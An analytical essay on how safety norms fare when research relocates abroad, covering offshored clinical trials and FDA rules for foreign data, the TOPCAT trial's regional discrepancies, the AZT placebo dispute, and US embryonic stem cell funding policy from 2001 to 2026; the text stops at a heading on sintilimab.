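# Safety Norms When Research Moves Abroad: Clinical Trials, Embryo and Pathogen Research, and Frontier AI

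## What moves when research moves, and how to tell whether safety suffers

Research relocation is the movement of research from one country, state or legal zone to another. Drug companies test medicines on patients overseas, scientists take posts in countries that allow their experiments, and firms register in places where they do little of their work. Their reasons include cost, access to patients and lighter rules. When research moves, its safety norms may or may not move with it. These are the practices, some of them required by law, that protect trial subjects, patients, staff and the public from harm.

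Research that moves abroad may or may not remain subject to its home country's rules. A US company that wants to sell a new heart drug at home can test it in Eastern European hospitals, but it still needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA accepts foreign results if the trial met an international standard of conduct and the agency can check the data. A fertility doctor may go abroad to offer a procedure that the doctor's own country bars, as a New York team did when it turned to Mexico for mitochondrial replacement, which combines material from two women's eggs. If the whole procedure takes place abroad, the doctor needs no approval from a regulator at home afterwards.

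### The research and its rules

A new drug normally passes through three phases of testing before approval. Phase 1 tests it in a small group, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. The first of these tests is called the first-in-human trial. Phase 2 tests whether the drug shows signs of working in patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, and regulators rely mostly on that comparison. Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) for the FDA to review. An independent ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, must also approve the study, including the information participants receive before they consent.

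Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for designing, running and recording trials on people. It is set by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the industry agree on common technical rules. *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (Galio, 2026) describes the newest version as a shift towards flexible, risk-based methods and dates the FDA's final guidance on it to September 2025. The latest text, ICH's *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2026), has an adoption date of 16 June 2026.

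Embryo research raises a different objection, that deriving human embryonic stem cells (hESC) destroys the embryo. These cells come from an early embryo and can become any cell type in the body. Some countries ban the work, some withhold public money and some license it. Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. In pathogen research, the dispute is over gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine, but some experiments make a pathogen more dangerous, and the people at risk include neighbours of the laboratory who never agreed to take part.

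### People, contracts and legal entities

Scientists and doctors who move abroad themselves are no longer bound by their home country's territorial law, or by the conditions on their grants if they give up the money. They come under the host country's law instead. Other ties are harder to drop, including a medical licence at home, their training, and the wish to publish in the same journals and find a job later. A government can also pass extraterritorial rules, which apply to conduct outside its territory, but to enforce them it has to find out what happened abroad.

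A company can stay where it is and pay others to do the work elsewhere. In drug development the usual contractor is a contract research organisation (CRO), a firm that runs trials for drug companies. Petryna (2007), in *Clinical Trials Offshored*, studied US-based CROs by working with regulators, health administrators and clinicians in Eastern Europe and Latin America, where the business was growing. The sponsor remains under home law and usually still wants home approval, but it can run the trial without a home ethics committee or hospital, and it delegates the daily duty to protect participants through a series of contracts. GCP is meant to maintain that protection when the work is contracted out. According to the law firm Sidley's *International Council Finalizes Modernized Global Good Clinical Practice Guideline* (2025), sponsors stay responsible for what they delegate and must assess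 whether the contractor's services are suitable. Contractors must report incidents that could affect participants' rights or the reliability of the results.

*When Experiments Travel*, Petryna's later book, follows trials of this kind through their ordinary course. *Offshoring Science*, a review of the book, contrasts this approach with a literature on international research ethics that grew mostly out of scandals. The 2007 article also raises a problem that compliance would not fix. If the standard way of running trials predicts safety problems poorly, a sponsor who moves a trial abroad exports that weakness too.

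A company can move its legal entity without moving anything else. A US corporation can take its charter from any state and do business in all of them. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) describes how states relaxed their chartering rules to attract the revenue, and how Delaware won with the rules that suit management best. A firm that reincorporates in another state is no longer subject to its old state's company law, but it must still follow the same workplace and product rules, because those depend on where its staff and customers are. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can likewise have their legal entity in one place, their computing in another and customers nearly everywhere.

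### Races to the bottom and to the top

Critics of globalisation expect that when firms can move, governments will compete for them by loosening rules in turn, because firms prefer rules that are cheap to follow. This is usually called a race to the bottom. The legal scholar Swire proposed "race to laxity" and "race to strictness" instead, to separate which way rules move from whether the movement is bad. Some economists, for example, defend looser rules as more efficient.

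Vogel and Kagan reviewed the evidence and found little sign of such a race. Environmental rules had barely affected where firms located, partly because compliance costs were modest, and US investment in dirty industries had grown faster in rich countries with strict rules than in poorer ones. The review cites Spar and Yoffie, who expect multinational firms to drag rules down mainly where products are interchangeable, differences between countries are large, and both sunk costs and transaction costs are small. Steelworks rarely meet these conditions. Clinical trials come closer because a sponsor can pool data from many hospitals under one protocol, wages differ widely, and the sponsor builds nothing at the sites. The reassuring findings about factories therefore apply only partly to trials.

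The opposite expectation is that exporters adopt the stricter standard of the market they sell to. David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state whose car emission limits other US states followed. An exporter has to meet the strict market's standard to sell there. Once it has paid to do so, it saves money by making all its products to that standard, and it gains if its own government imposes the same standard on local rivals. Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) named the European Union's version.

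Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) sets out the conditions under which a market's rules spread abroad. The market must be large, and its government must be both able to enforce strict rules and inclined to write them. The target of the rule must be unable to move away, and firms must find it impossible or unprofitable to keep separate standards for separate markets, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. The condition about movement matters most for relocation. A rule on what consumers may buy is hard to escape because consumers stay put, whereas a company can easily change its place of incorporation, or a ship its flag. A firm that does not need the market can also ignore its rules. An EU law on recyclable parts and toxic metals in vehicles barely affected US car makers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Japanese and Korean makers, who had a strong presence there, adjusted.

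Evidence for the California effect is much stronger for products than for methods of production. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports a pattern consistent with trading up among developing countries that export cars to places with tighter emission rules. *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet 2002) examined the wider costs of cutting pollution in US states from 1977 to 1994 and found at best a minor role for California. Vogel and Kagan cite Fritz Scharpf's explanation that steel from a dirty furnace looks the same as steel from a clean one, so producers have no reason to adopt a foreign rule about furnaces.

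Nearly all safety norms in research are rules about process, and a pill carries no trace of whether the people who tested it gave consent. The California effect can still work for drug research because regulators examine data as well as pills. They can refuse data from a trial that broke GCP, which makes a rule about conduct a condition of sale. Vogel and Kagan describe a parallel in the fur trade, where a European ban tied to the use of leg-hold traps strengthened policy in Canada and, to a lesser degree, in the United States. The European ban on hormone-treated beef did not change US policy, because the cost of adjusting was too high.

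Rules on process can also tighten through agreement between governments. In *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, Holzinger and Sommerer counted 918 changes to 17 environmental limits in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005, and 865 of them made the limit stricter. Theory predicts that limits on production processes will loosen, but 229 of the 253 changes to those limits also made them stricter. Joining international environmental institutions explained the trend, while openness to trade did not. The study is a limited guide to research because it counts rules on paper, and several Eastern European countries never implemented their very strict limits. It also describes the general trend across countries, whereas a mover needs only one permissive jurisdiction, a place whose rules or enforcement allow what the old place restricts.

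### Arbitrage, ethics dumping and what the mover still needs

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a place because its rules are lighter. Identifying it requires knowing the motive, which outsiders seldom do. Boyd (2009), in *Clinical Research in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, lists both cheap labour and regulatory burden among the reasons drug trials moved, mostly to middle-income countries, so a given trial abroad may involve a good deal of arbitrage or none.

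Ethics dumping means doing research in a poorer or less regulated country that the sponsor's own country would not allow. The term comes from the European Commission, whose call for research proposals, *Reducing the risk of exporting non ethical practices to third countries*, linked the danger to work outside the EU without proper compliance structures and follow-up. It can be unintentional. Times Higher Education's *Global efforts are required to eradicate ethics dumping* includes researchers who seek consent in ways that ignore local languages or literacy levels. The blogger reidarlie (2018) complained that a casebook from TRUST, the Commission-funded project on the subject, leaves the meaning of the term unclear.

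The problem goes beyond wording, as an old dispute over HIV trials shows. Boyd recounts trials in low- and middle-income countries that compared the drug AZT with a placebo for preventing transmission from mother to child, although a US study had already shown that AZT worked. Critics held that giving anyone a placebo was unethical after that result. Defenders replied that the proven course of treatment was too expensive and impractical in those countries, so a trial had to test whether something simpler was better than the lack of treatment women there faced. The trials fit the definition of ethics dumping, yet reasonable people disagreed about whether they wronged anyone. Boyd asks whether the host country's or the rich country's ethics committee should decide.

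For predicting what will happen to a safety norm, the definitions matter less than whether the mover would lose something it still needs by breaking the norm. That might be access to a market, a grant, a professional reputation or the host country's permission to work. The company with the heart drug needs the FDA. The fertility doctor needs the host's permission and perhaps the respect of colleagues. The European Commission has tried to tie a norm to money by making TRUST's code of conduct a mandatory reference for grant applicants. In *Why values*, Andanda, who helped develop the code, reports that ethics dumping still appears in new forms despite the many codes against it, and argues that rules without shared values will not end it.

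### Why a difference between countries is hard to read

If research sites abroad look worse than sites at home, staff there may have broken the rules more often (conduct), the sites or patients may have differed from the start (selection), or someone may have looked harder for problems in one place (detection). These explanations can all be true at once, and in one large trial they probably were.

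TOPCAT tested the drug spironolactone against a placebo in 3,445 people with a form of heart failure, at 233 sites in six countries. Russia and Georgia supplied 49% of the patients from 45 of the sites. Patients there had a cardiovascular death, a survived cardiac arrest or a hospital stay for heart failure at a rate of 2.4 per 100 patient-years, compared with 11.5 in the Americas. Spironolactone seemed to lower the rate of these events by 18% in the Americas (hazard ratio 0.82) but not to lower it in Russia and Georgia (hazard ratio 1.10). Chance could explain the difference between those two effects (p = 0.12), but it is very unlikely to explain the difference in event rates.

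Patient selection explains part of it. *Detection and Management of Geographic Disparities in the TOPCAT Trial*, a report on the work of the trial's safety monitoring board, notes that patients in Russia and Georgia qualified mostly because of a recent hospital stay, since a blood test for heart failure was not available there at first. Later tests suggested mild heart failure or none. The board noticed the low event rates during the trial and recommended enrolling a larger share of patients in North America.

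Conduct explains another part. In *Spironolactone Metabolites in TOPCAT*, de Denus, O'Meara and colleagues tested the blood of some participants assigned to spironolactone for canrenone, which the body makes from the drug. They found none in 30% of the Russians, against 3% of participants from the United States and Canada. The test cannot show whether patients skipped their pills or staff never handed them out. Site records had suggested better adherence in Russia and Georgia, where only 7.3% of participants had stopped the study drug at eight months, against 21.7% in the Americas. Ranking the sites by these records would have put the wrong ones first. Reports of serious adverse events were also about half as common in Russia and Georgia, which could mean healthier patients, fewer pills taken or unrecorded harm.

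Ordinary medical care also differs between countries. *An assessment of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) for non-communicable diseases (NCDs)* notes that trials in less developed countries tend to report more favourable results, and that the difference could often be real. A treatment can beat usual care in a poor country but only match it in a rich one.

Inspection figures can also mislead. In May 2025 the FDA said that foreign factories making food and medical products had often had weeks to prepare for its visits, while most US factories got no warning, and that it still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad. Advance notice should make problems easier to hide, so the true gap could be wider than reported. It could also be narrower if inspectors went abroad mainly to plants that already worried them. Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*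 reported that the agency once planned a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced inspections, which is a good way to test the effect of notice.

Who pays the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment on environmental audits of industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were usually higher. Once the experiment rewarded accuracy, auditors reported more truthfully and the plants cut their pollution.

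A good comparison would therefore run the same protocol at home and abroad, with a central laboratory confirming that patients have the disease. It would include at least one measure that doesn't rely on the sites' own records, such as the canrenone test. Inspectors would choose sites at random in both places, give the same notice and be paid by someone other than the site. The comparison would also need to establish what would have happened without the move, because a trial that stays at home under stricter rules is a very different baseline from a trial that never takes place. TOPCAT meets some of these conditions. Embryo and pathogen research meet almost none, because laboratories don't share a protocol and serious accidents are too rare to compare country by country. The evidence in those fields mostly covers where scientists went and which rules they then worked under.

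## Did stem cell research leave the United States after 2001?

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the US government would fund research on human embryonic stem cells only if the cell lines already existed that day. A line is a stock of cells that a laboratory keeps growing from a single embryo. Federal money could not pay for deriving new lines, which means taking the cells out of an embryo, or for research on lines derived later with private money. The policy did not ban any of this work, and companies, charities and state governments could still fund it. But the policy could come close to a ban for university scientists, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency, pays for most academic biomedical research in the United States.

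Whether Bush's policy looks harsh depends on what it is compared with. Since the 1996 fiscal year, Congress had barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, and James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, relied on funding from the biotechnology company Geron. In August 2000, under President Clinton, NIH offered to fund research on lines that others had derived privately, but it had made no grants when Bush took office. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) point out that Bush's policy opened the first clear path to federal money. It was still more restrictive than Clinton's plan, which scientists had been counting on.

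The policy became more restrictive over time. Bush had spoken of more than sixty eligible lines, but five years later Levine (2006) counted 21 approved lines in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*. All of them had been derived on mouse cells, which makes it harder to turn laboratory results into treatments. Scientists who wanted to use newer lines as well had to do so in a physically separate laboratory. Congress voted to loosen the policy in July 2006, and Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009, though the older ban on federal funding for deriving new lines stayed in force.

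### Roger Pedersen

Roger Pedersen, a noted stem cell scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, left for the University of Cambridge in 2001. His departure became news at almost the same time as Bush's announcement and added to fears that the policy would drive the field abroad. Levine reports, however, that Pedersen decided to leave before the policy existed and gave political uncertainty as a key reason. That spring, NIH had cancelled the meeting to review its first grant applications in the field, pending a review by the new administration. Pedersen's case is evidence that unsettled rules can push a scientist to leave, but we can learn little from it about the effect of the policy that followed or how many less famous scientists also left.

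### Counting papers

Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, looked for the effect in publications. They identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and compared their authors' countries with those in two fields that the policy did not restrict: other stem cell research, and RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that became popular at about the same time. They also classified other countries by their rules on embryonic stem cells, counting ten as constrained, including Germany, Japan, France and Italy, and 34 as permissive ("flexible" in the paper), including Britain, Israel, China and Singapore.

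| Share of papers by authors' country | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Permissive countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The US share of embryonic stem cell papers is not below its share of the other two, as it should be if the policy had driven the field out of the country. Extending the count of other stem cell papers back to 1980 raises the US share of those papers only to 31%. The constrained countries produced less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their strength in the neighbouring fields would predict. A law that bars the work seems to reduce it far more than a rule that withholds one source of money.

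The classification behind that second comparison is partly a matter of judgement. Vakili and colleagues gave each country a single label for the whole period, although several changed their rules, and they put Japan among the constrained countries while Furman and colleagues list it among the more permissive ones. Without Japan, the constrained countries' share drops to roughly 7% of embryonic stem cell papers, against about 19% and 15% in the comparison fields, so the gap stays about as wide proportionally. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with little interest in the field has few scientists to lobby against a strict law.

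From 2002 to 2010, US scientists publishing embryonic stem cell papers partnered with colleagues in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with colleagues in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times in the comparison fields. This is weaker evidence that Americans sought out looser rules than it appears, because the 3.9 ratio mostly reflects how other countries' laws had affected the supply of colleagues. The paper counts in the table suggest how many partners were available. Permissive countries produced about 1.5 times as many papers as constrained ones in both comparison fields, which matches the partnering ratio, but almost five times as many in embryonic stem cells. US scientists who chose foreign partners without regard to local laws would therefore have had a ratio at least as high as 3.9.

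Better evidence of a response comes from the type of work that Americans did with foreigners. Vakili and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Moon and Cho that separated derivation, the creation of new stem cell lines, from the rest of the field. US scientists' performance in derivation fell about 6% relative to their performance in the field overall. Permissive countries shifted towards derivation, and between 2002 and 2005 their share of derivation papers was 17.8% higher than their share of the whole field. US collaboration with those countries also leaned towards derivation. Federal money had never been available for derivation, so the 2001 policy cannot have cut its funding directly. It more likely reduced demand, since a new line was of little use to American laboratories that depended on NIH grants. The effect on the field's total was small because derivation made up less than a tenth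 of the papers.

### An early fall and a recovery

Furman and colleagues found much more damage. They began with 16 articles on human embryonic stem cells that an NIH report of June 2001 had treated as the foundations of the field, and followed the papers that cited them until 2007. For comparison they used 51 founding articles on RNA interference. Their method, difference-in-differences, asks how the gap between US and foreign output changed after the policy in one field, and then subtracts the change in the other field. In ratio form the estimate is roughly:

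(US growth ÷ foreign growth in papers building on embryonic stem cell work) ÷ (US growth ÷ foreign growth in papers building on RNA interference)

A value of 1 means no effect, and 0.6 means that US output was 40% below the expected level. The regression also adjusts for calendar year, the age of each founding article and how often that article tends to be cited.

The shortfall in US output was 59% in 2002 and 2003 but only 29% from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Output recovered almost completely among scientists at the 25 leading research universities but only partly among those at other institutions. The shortfall was largest for papers whose authors all worked in the United States. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then showed no effect.

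The policy alone probably doesn't explain these results, because the estimated shortfall was already 51% in 2001. Bush announced the policy in August of that year, and Furman and colleagues allow six months to a year between starting a project and publishing it, so the policy can hardly have caused that drop. They attribute it to the uncertainty that followed the 2000 election, but that also leaves little time for publications to fall. Foreign groups may have been catching up with an American discovery. Furman and colleagues used RNA interference, another field with American origins, to control for this, but the match can't be very exact with only 16 founding articles on one side. They also tried other stem cell research as the control and found a clear US shortfall only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that test because scientists who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily switch to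 mouse or adult cells, which would distort the comparison.

The two studies can both be right. Only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells appeared in the five years after Thomson's discovery, about 2% of the total that Vakili and colleagues counted. A sharp fall in those years would barely change a share calculated over the whole decade. Furman and colleagues measured growth year by year and counted papers that cite the early work, a broader set that includes research mentioning these cells only in passing. The early loss was probably real, but by the end of the decade it no longer had much effect on the national total.

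They differ more seriously on why the field recovered. Vakili and colleagues emphasize state funding. California's voters approved Proposition 71 in November 2004, which promised about $3 billion over ten years, and Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey, Maryland and New York also funded research. By 2007 state funding had reached $250 million a year. Publications rose in the states that funded early and fell in those that never did, and California alone came to account for 30% of US papers in the field. But Furman and colleagues date the start of the recovery to 2004, before any state had awarded grants. New Jersey awarded the first in December 2005, and lawsuits delayed California's until April 2006.

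Private money fits the timing better. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations by 2006. Private money would also explain why rich universities recovered first. State money then influenced where later growth occurred, but its separate effect is hard to measure because the states that paid often had strong laboratories already.

### Did the scientists themselves move?

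Levine surveyed stem cell scientists at US institutions in autumn 2005 and other biomedical researchers a few months later. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem cell scientists thought they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem cell scientists in states with restrictive laws were more inclined to leave, by about one point on a ten-point scale, even after controlling for age, tenure and whatever made those states unattractive to biomedical researchers in general. Stem cell scientists also favoured California and Massachusetts as places to work far more than other researchers did.

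Stated intentions to move are weak evidence that people moved. Only about a third of the people invited to take the survey replied, and those thinking about leaving may have been more likely to do so. The survey could not reach anyone who had already left. When asked for the single most important influence on a move, 37% of laboratory heads chose the strength of the network of collaborators at the new location and 15% chose state funding.

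Levine also asked about job offers and published those answers separately in *Nature Biotechnology*, as *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Stem cell scientists had received more offers, especially from abroad, than colleagues in less disputed fields. But BioEdge's news summary of the findings, *Are Stem Cell Scientists Migrating?*, reports that there were "too few international offers" for firm conclusions.

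The addresses that scientists list on their papers provide a more direct record. Among US life scientists who moved to another city between 1998 and 2008, those working on human embryonic stem cells were about as likely as the rest to go abroad until 2002. Their rate jumped in 2003 but quickly fell back, and it was below the general rate after 2005. The jump came soon after the policy, which suggests a link, but it was not statistically significant. There is clearer evidence that California attracted these scientists. The share of moving embryonic stem cell scientists who went there from elsewhere rose from about 5% in 2003 to about 12% in 2006, then returned to the roughly 7% that was normal for life scientists. Fewer of those already in California left. These records rule out an exodus from the United States, but they understate the policy's influence on careers because they miss students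 who avoided the field and foreigners who never came.

Unlike Pedersen, then, most American scientists stayed where they were and changed who paid them or whom they worked with. Collaboration can still move part of the research abroad. A scientist who stays in Boston and writes papers with a group in Israel remains under US and Massachusetts law, while the part of the work that uses embryos comes under Israeli law.

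### Oversight in the places that gained

The Bush policy aimed to protect embryos by keeping public money from encouraging their destruction, and research elsewhere got round that aim. It did much less to protect others involved, such as egg and embryo donors. It required donors' consent for the lines it approved, but a US company using its own money needed no federal licence to derive a new line. Work in Britain or California should therefore be compared partly with work in private American laboratories, whose duties depended on state law and the institution's own rules.

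Britain, where Pedersen moved, allowed more embryo research than the United States would fund, but supervised it more closely. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, a laboratory needs a licence to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body, and working without one is a crime. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses each research project separately, and only if it is satisfied that the project serves a purpose listed in the law and needs to use embryos. The Act also forbade keeping an embryo in culture beyond 14 days.

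Proposition 71 created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine, which required each institution it funded to have a committee review the research, set standards for donors' consent, and barred payments to egg donors beyond their expenses. In 2006 the state extended the limit on payment to research that the institute did not fund. These rules were more specific than any the federal government imposed on private research. Their weak point was the institute's lack of independence, since it also existed to promote the field and its board included leaders of universities that wanted its grants.

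Singapore's formal limits resembled Britain's. A 2004 law banned reproductive cloning and the growth of embryos beyond 14 days. But ethics committees and the health ministry handled everyday supervision rather than a dedicated authority, and Singapore had no general law on human biomedical research until 2015. The country produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers but only 1% of papers in each comparison field, so by this measure it was among the places that gained most.

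South Korea also gained, with 5% of the papers against 2–3% in the comparison fields, but it had the worst known failure. Hwang Woo-suk's team at Seoul National University reported deriving stem cell lines, including some matched to patients, from cloned embryos. The results were fraudulent, and the team had used eggs from paid donors and from junior women in its laboratory. An American scientist, Gerald Schatten of the University of Pittsburgh, was a senior author of the 2005 paper, which suggests that having a US partner does not guarantee US supervision. One scandal can't establish a national rate of misconduct, and Hwang's fame made his laboratory more likely than most to be scrutinized.

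The written rules in Britain and California permitted more kinds of stem cell research than US federal policy did, but set stricter requirements for how it was done. The studies of publications and mobility cannot show whether practice matched these rules, because they record where authors worked, not how donors were treated. Scientists in all these places also had professional guidelines, some of which had no legal force.

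### The restrictions of 2026

Federal policy tightened again on 22 January 2026, when NIH (2026) stopped funding research that uses fetal tissue from elective abortions, both in its own laboratories and in those it supports elsewhere. It funded 77 projects using human fetal tissue in fiscal year 2024. According to HealthDay (2026), the decision revives a June 2019 policy that President Biden reversed in 2021.

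A day later NIH (2026) paused its review of new embryonic stem cell lines and asked whether other methods could replace these cells. Like the 2001 policy, the pause limits federal money to lines already on a list, but it restricts scientists much less. They can still use 503 approved lines, compared with 21 in 2006. NIH had approved no new line since December 2023, and many laboratories now make similar cells by reprogramming adult ones, which destroys no embryo.

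NIH's next decision could matter more than the pause. On 24 April, when public comment closed, ISSCR (2026), the field's international society, urged NIH to resume approvals and keep funding the work. Washington Examiner's *Anti-abortion Republicans call on NIH to stop human embryonic stem cell research* (2026) reported that 23 members of Congress asked the agency the same day to halt the use of embryonic stem cells altogether. Such a halt would go well beyond the 2001 policy.

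Some American scientists are again leaving or thinking about it. Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026) describes foreign universities recruiting them with promises of stable funding and academic freedom. These departures follow cuts across US research, and nothing links them to the rules on embryonic cells or fetal tissue. A stem cell scientist who leaves now may be reacting to the cuts, the pause or both, and the address on a paper won't show which.

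## How drug approval rules follow clinical trials abroad

Stem cell scientists could avoid the conditions on NIH grants by finding other money, but a drug company cannot sell a drug in the United States, the world's largest drug market, without the FDA's approval. The agency can refuse evidence from a trial that broke its standards, wherever the trial took place. A growing share of the trial evidence submitted to the FDA comes from China.

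Bollyky's *Maintaining America's Leadership in Biomedical Innovation* (2026), testimony to a House subcommittee, reports that China's share of the world's new clinical trials rose from 1% in 2009 to about 30% in 2024. Bollyky, a health policy specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, took both figures from a report by the data company IQVIA. He dates that report to July 2024, so the 2024 figure can't cover the whole year.

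According to a National Bureau of Economic Research report cited by BioSpace, China had just under 8% of trials in 2010 and had passed the United States in newly registered trials by 2020. The starting figure probably differs so much from IQVIA's because registries include trials started by hospitals and universities, while IQVIA mostly tracks companies. A study in *JAMA* instead counted drug-development programmes by country of origin. China's share grew from 8.0% to 32.3% between 2015 and 2024, while the US share fell from 48.2% to 37.4%, according to a summary of the study in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*.

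These counts don't measure relocation directly, because they include Chinese companies testing their own drugs in China. The *JAMA* study's worldwide total rose from 10,417 programmes to 18,999, so the number of American programmes grew from roughly 5,000 to 7,100 even as their share fell. Some of those American programmes run their trials abroad, but much of China's rise comes from a new industry rather than from research that left the United States. The FDA has to judge the data either way, since US firms often buy the rights to Chinese drugs.

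### Why early trials went abroad

Trials were moving abroad well before China's rise. By 2010 more than half of all trial sites were outside the United States, and 80% of applications to market a drug there contained foreign data, according to *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials*, a briefing by the law firm Cooley. The earliest tests, Phase 1 trials, have shifted more recently. Martin Makary, then FDA commissioner, said in April 2026 that China had started four times as many of them as the United States since at least 2024.

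Bollyky reports that early trials in China run three to five times faster than American ones, at a third to half of the cost. Large Chinese hospitals that specialise in one disease can enrol hundreds of patients at a single site. Many of these patients have never taken drugs for their illness, which makes a new drug's effect easier to see. Makary put the average time from a company's first formal request for advice to permission to start a trial at about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. That gap is much smaller than the gap in overall speed, so if both comparisons are right, recruitment accounts for a good part of China's advantage. In that case, granting permission faster in the United States would not remove the advantage.

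Under Australia's notification route, an ethics committee reviews the trial and the sponsor then notifies the national drug regulator, which can inspect or stop the trial but does not have to approve it first. This rule is lighter than the American one, but it keeps the main check and moves it to another body. Some companies also left because of problems at the FDA. The consultant Charlie Paterson told Applied Clinical Trials, in *FDA Reaffirms GCP Standards Amid Growing Concerns Over Foreign Clinical Trial Data* (2026), that reduced capacity and staff turnover at the agency had led companies to seek guidance from other regulators.

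### What a company must show

A company that tests a drug abroad can include the foreign hospitals in an investigational new drug application (IND), and the FDA then reviews the plan before anyone takes the drug. The company can also run the trial without an IND and submit the results to the FDA later, under the terms of 21 CFR 312.120. FDA's *Human Subject Protection* (2008), the notice that introduced the current version of that regulation, explains the terms.

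The trial must be well designed and well run, and it must follow good clinical practice (GCP). An independent ethics committee must approve it before it starts and keep reviewing it while it runs. Each participant, or a legal representative, must give documented consent, with narrow exceptions for life-threatening emergencies. The FDA must be able to inspect the site to check the data if it considers this necessary.

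A bare statement that the trial followed the ICH guideline does not satisfy the agency. The company has to supply eleven kinds of information, including:

- the investigators' qualifications and a description of the research facilities
- a detailed summary of the protocol and results
- how staff obtained consent and what participants received for taking part
- how the company monitored the trial and trained the investigators

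The sponsor must also name the ethics committee and keep records of its members' qualifications. The FDA does not prescribe the committee's procedures because it considers that different procedures can protect people equally well.

If the FDA wants hospital records to confirm the data, the company must provide them. Where the host country's law forbids disclosure, the company and the FDA must agree on another way to check the data. A company can ask the FDA to waive any requirement. Without a waiver, the FDA will not count a trial in a drug's favour if the trial broke GCP or the agency cannot validate its data. The company must still submit the results, because they may reveal a danger that counts against the drug. The FDA can also withdraw an approval if it later finds false data and the remaining evidence is too weak.

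When an application's clinical evidence comes entirely from abroad, a separate regulation, 21 CFR 314.106, also requires the FDA to find that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

### Placebos and the Declaration of Helsinki

Before October 2008, the regulation on foreign trials relied on the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of research ethics by the World Medical Association. Companies had to follow its 1989 version or the host country's law, whichever protected participants better. The Declaration entitled every patient in a study, including those in the control group, to the best proven treatment. The main question in a 1997 dispute over HIV trials was whether this meant the best treatment in the world or the best available locally.

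These were the AZT trials that Boyd recounts. The earlier study, published in 1994, had found that a long course of the drug cut transmission by about two thirds. Lurie and Wolfe (1997), of the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected in *Unethical Trials of Interventions to Reduce Perinatal Transmission* to 15 trials that gave some or all of the women no antiretroviral drug. They accepted testing shorter, cheaper courses of AZT but thought researchers should compare them with the proven long course, as one team in Thailand was doing. Angell (1997), an editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, agreed in *The Ethics of Clinical Research in the Third World*. She feared that a local standard of care would let researchers do to poor people abroad what they could not do at home.

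In *Ethical Complexities of Conducting Research in Developing Countries* (1997), Varmus and Satcher, who led the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials their agencies funded. They argued that the long course cost more than $800 for each mother and baby, and that if a short course did worse in a direct comparison, health ministries would still not know whether it was better than no treatment. They also argued that American results were an unreliable guide because many of the women were anaemic, breastfed their babies or came to a clinic late in pregnancy. Early in 1998 a placebo trial in Thailand found that a short course halved transmission, and the US agencies stopped giving placebos in their other trials. The other Thai team later got useful results without a placebo group, which supports the critics' claim that there was an alternative.

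These trials followed a different standard from American ones, but whether it was lower depends on the comparison. Women on placebo got less than they would have had in Boston, but no less than they would have had without the trial, and the trials sought a treatment that the women's own countries could afford. The case for a local standard is much weaker when a company could supply the better treatment and wants the results for a richer market. In 2001 the US company Discovery Laboratories planned to test Surfaxin, a lung treatment for premature babies, against a placebo in Latin America, although American hospitals already had effective drugs of the same kind. Public Citizen publicised the plan, and the company redesigned the trial.

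In 2000 the World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki to allow placebos only where no proven treatment existed, and to assure participants of the best proven treatment once a study ended. Two years later it added that strong scientific reasons could also justify a placebo. The FDA rejected the 2000 text because it held that the placebo paragraph conflicted with US law, which requires "adequate and well-controlled" trials, and that treatment after a study was a matter of health policy outside its mission. It also did not want its regulation to depend on a document that others could change. In 2008 it therefore replaced the Declaration with good clinical practice (GCP) in its rules for foreign trials.

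Supporters of the change noted that GCP covers monitoring and records in much more detail. Critics replied that regulators and drug companies had written the ICH guideline, whereas the Declaration came from 82 national medical associations, and several asked the FDA to require both. Relias Media's *FDA amended rule on non-IND foreign trials criticized* reported health advocates' view that the change weakened ethical protection. They were right that the regulation no longer specified what a control group must receive. An ethics committee in the host country now decides that, so a trial like the one planned for Surfaxin could follow the required procedures and still use a placebo. The change also gave the FDA firmer grounds for refusing data it could not check.

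### Sintilimab and the American patient

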